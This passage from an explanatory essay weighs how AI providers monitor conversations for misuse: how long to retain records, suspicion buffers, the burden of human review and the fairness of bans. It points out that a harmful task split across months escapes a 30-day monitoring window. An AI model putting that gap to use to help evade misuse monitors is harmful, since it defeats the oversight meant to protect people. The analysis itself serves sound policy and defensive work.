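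Keeping less data reduces this risk but also weakens the monitor. Anthropic's 30-day record for its most capable models could never contain all three of the tenant's remarks at once, because they run from March to June. It would also never contain all the parts of a harmful task that someone divided over the same months. A user-level buffer stores only 30 requests rather than a full history, but it selects the most suspicious ones, which for an honest user may be embarrassing questions about drugs, illness or crime. A company could store only the scores, but then the second model would have no text to read.

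Somebody also has to decide how to handle flagged conversations. In the example above, human reviewers would read nearly 100,000 innocent conversations to find 95 harmful ones. If a language model does the first review, fewer people read private messages, but the model may repeat the monitor's mistakes. When the system groups accounts, reviewing one suspicious user can also mean reading the conversations of strangers who asked something similar.

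A wrong flag does the user little harm if it only triggers another automatic check, but a wrong ban can cut someone off from their work. It would be sensible to let software handle the mild responses and to require a person's judgement, with a right of appeal, before a ban or a report to the police. The reviewer may still need facts from outside the record. In OpenAI's employment case, for instance, a reviewer with a complete history of the cover letters would still have had to find out whether the applicants existed.
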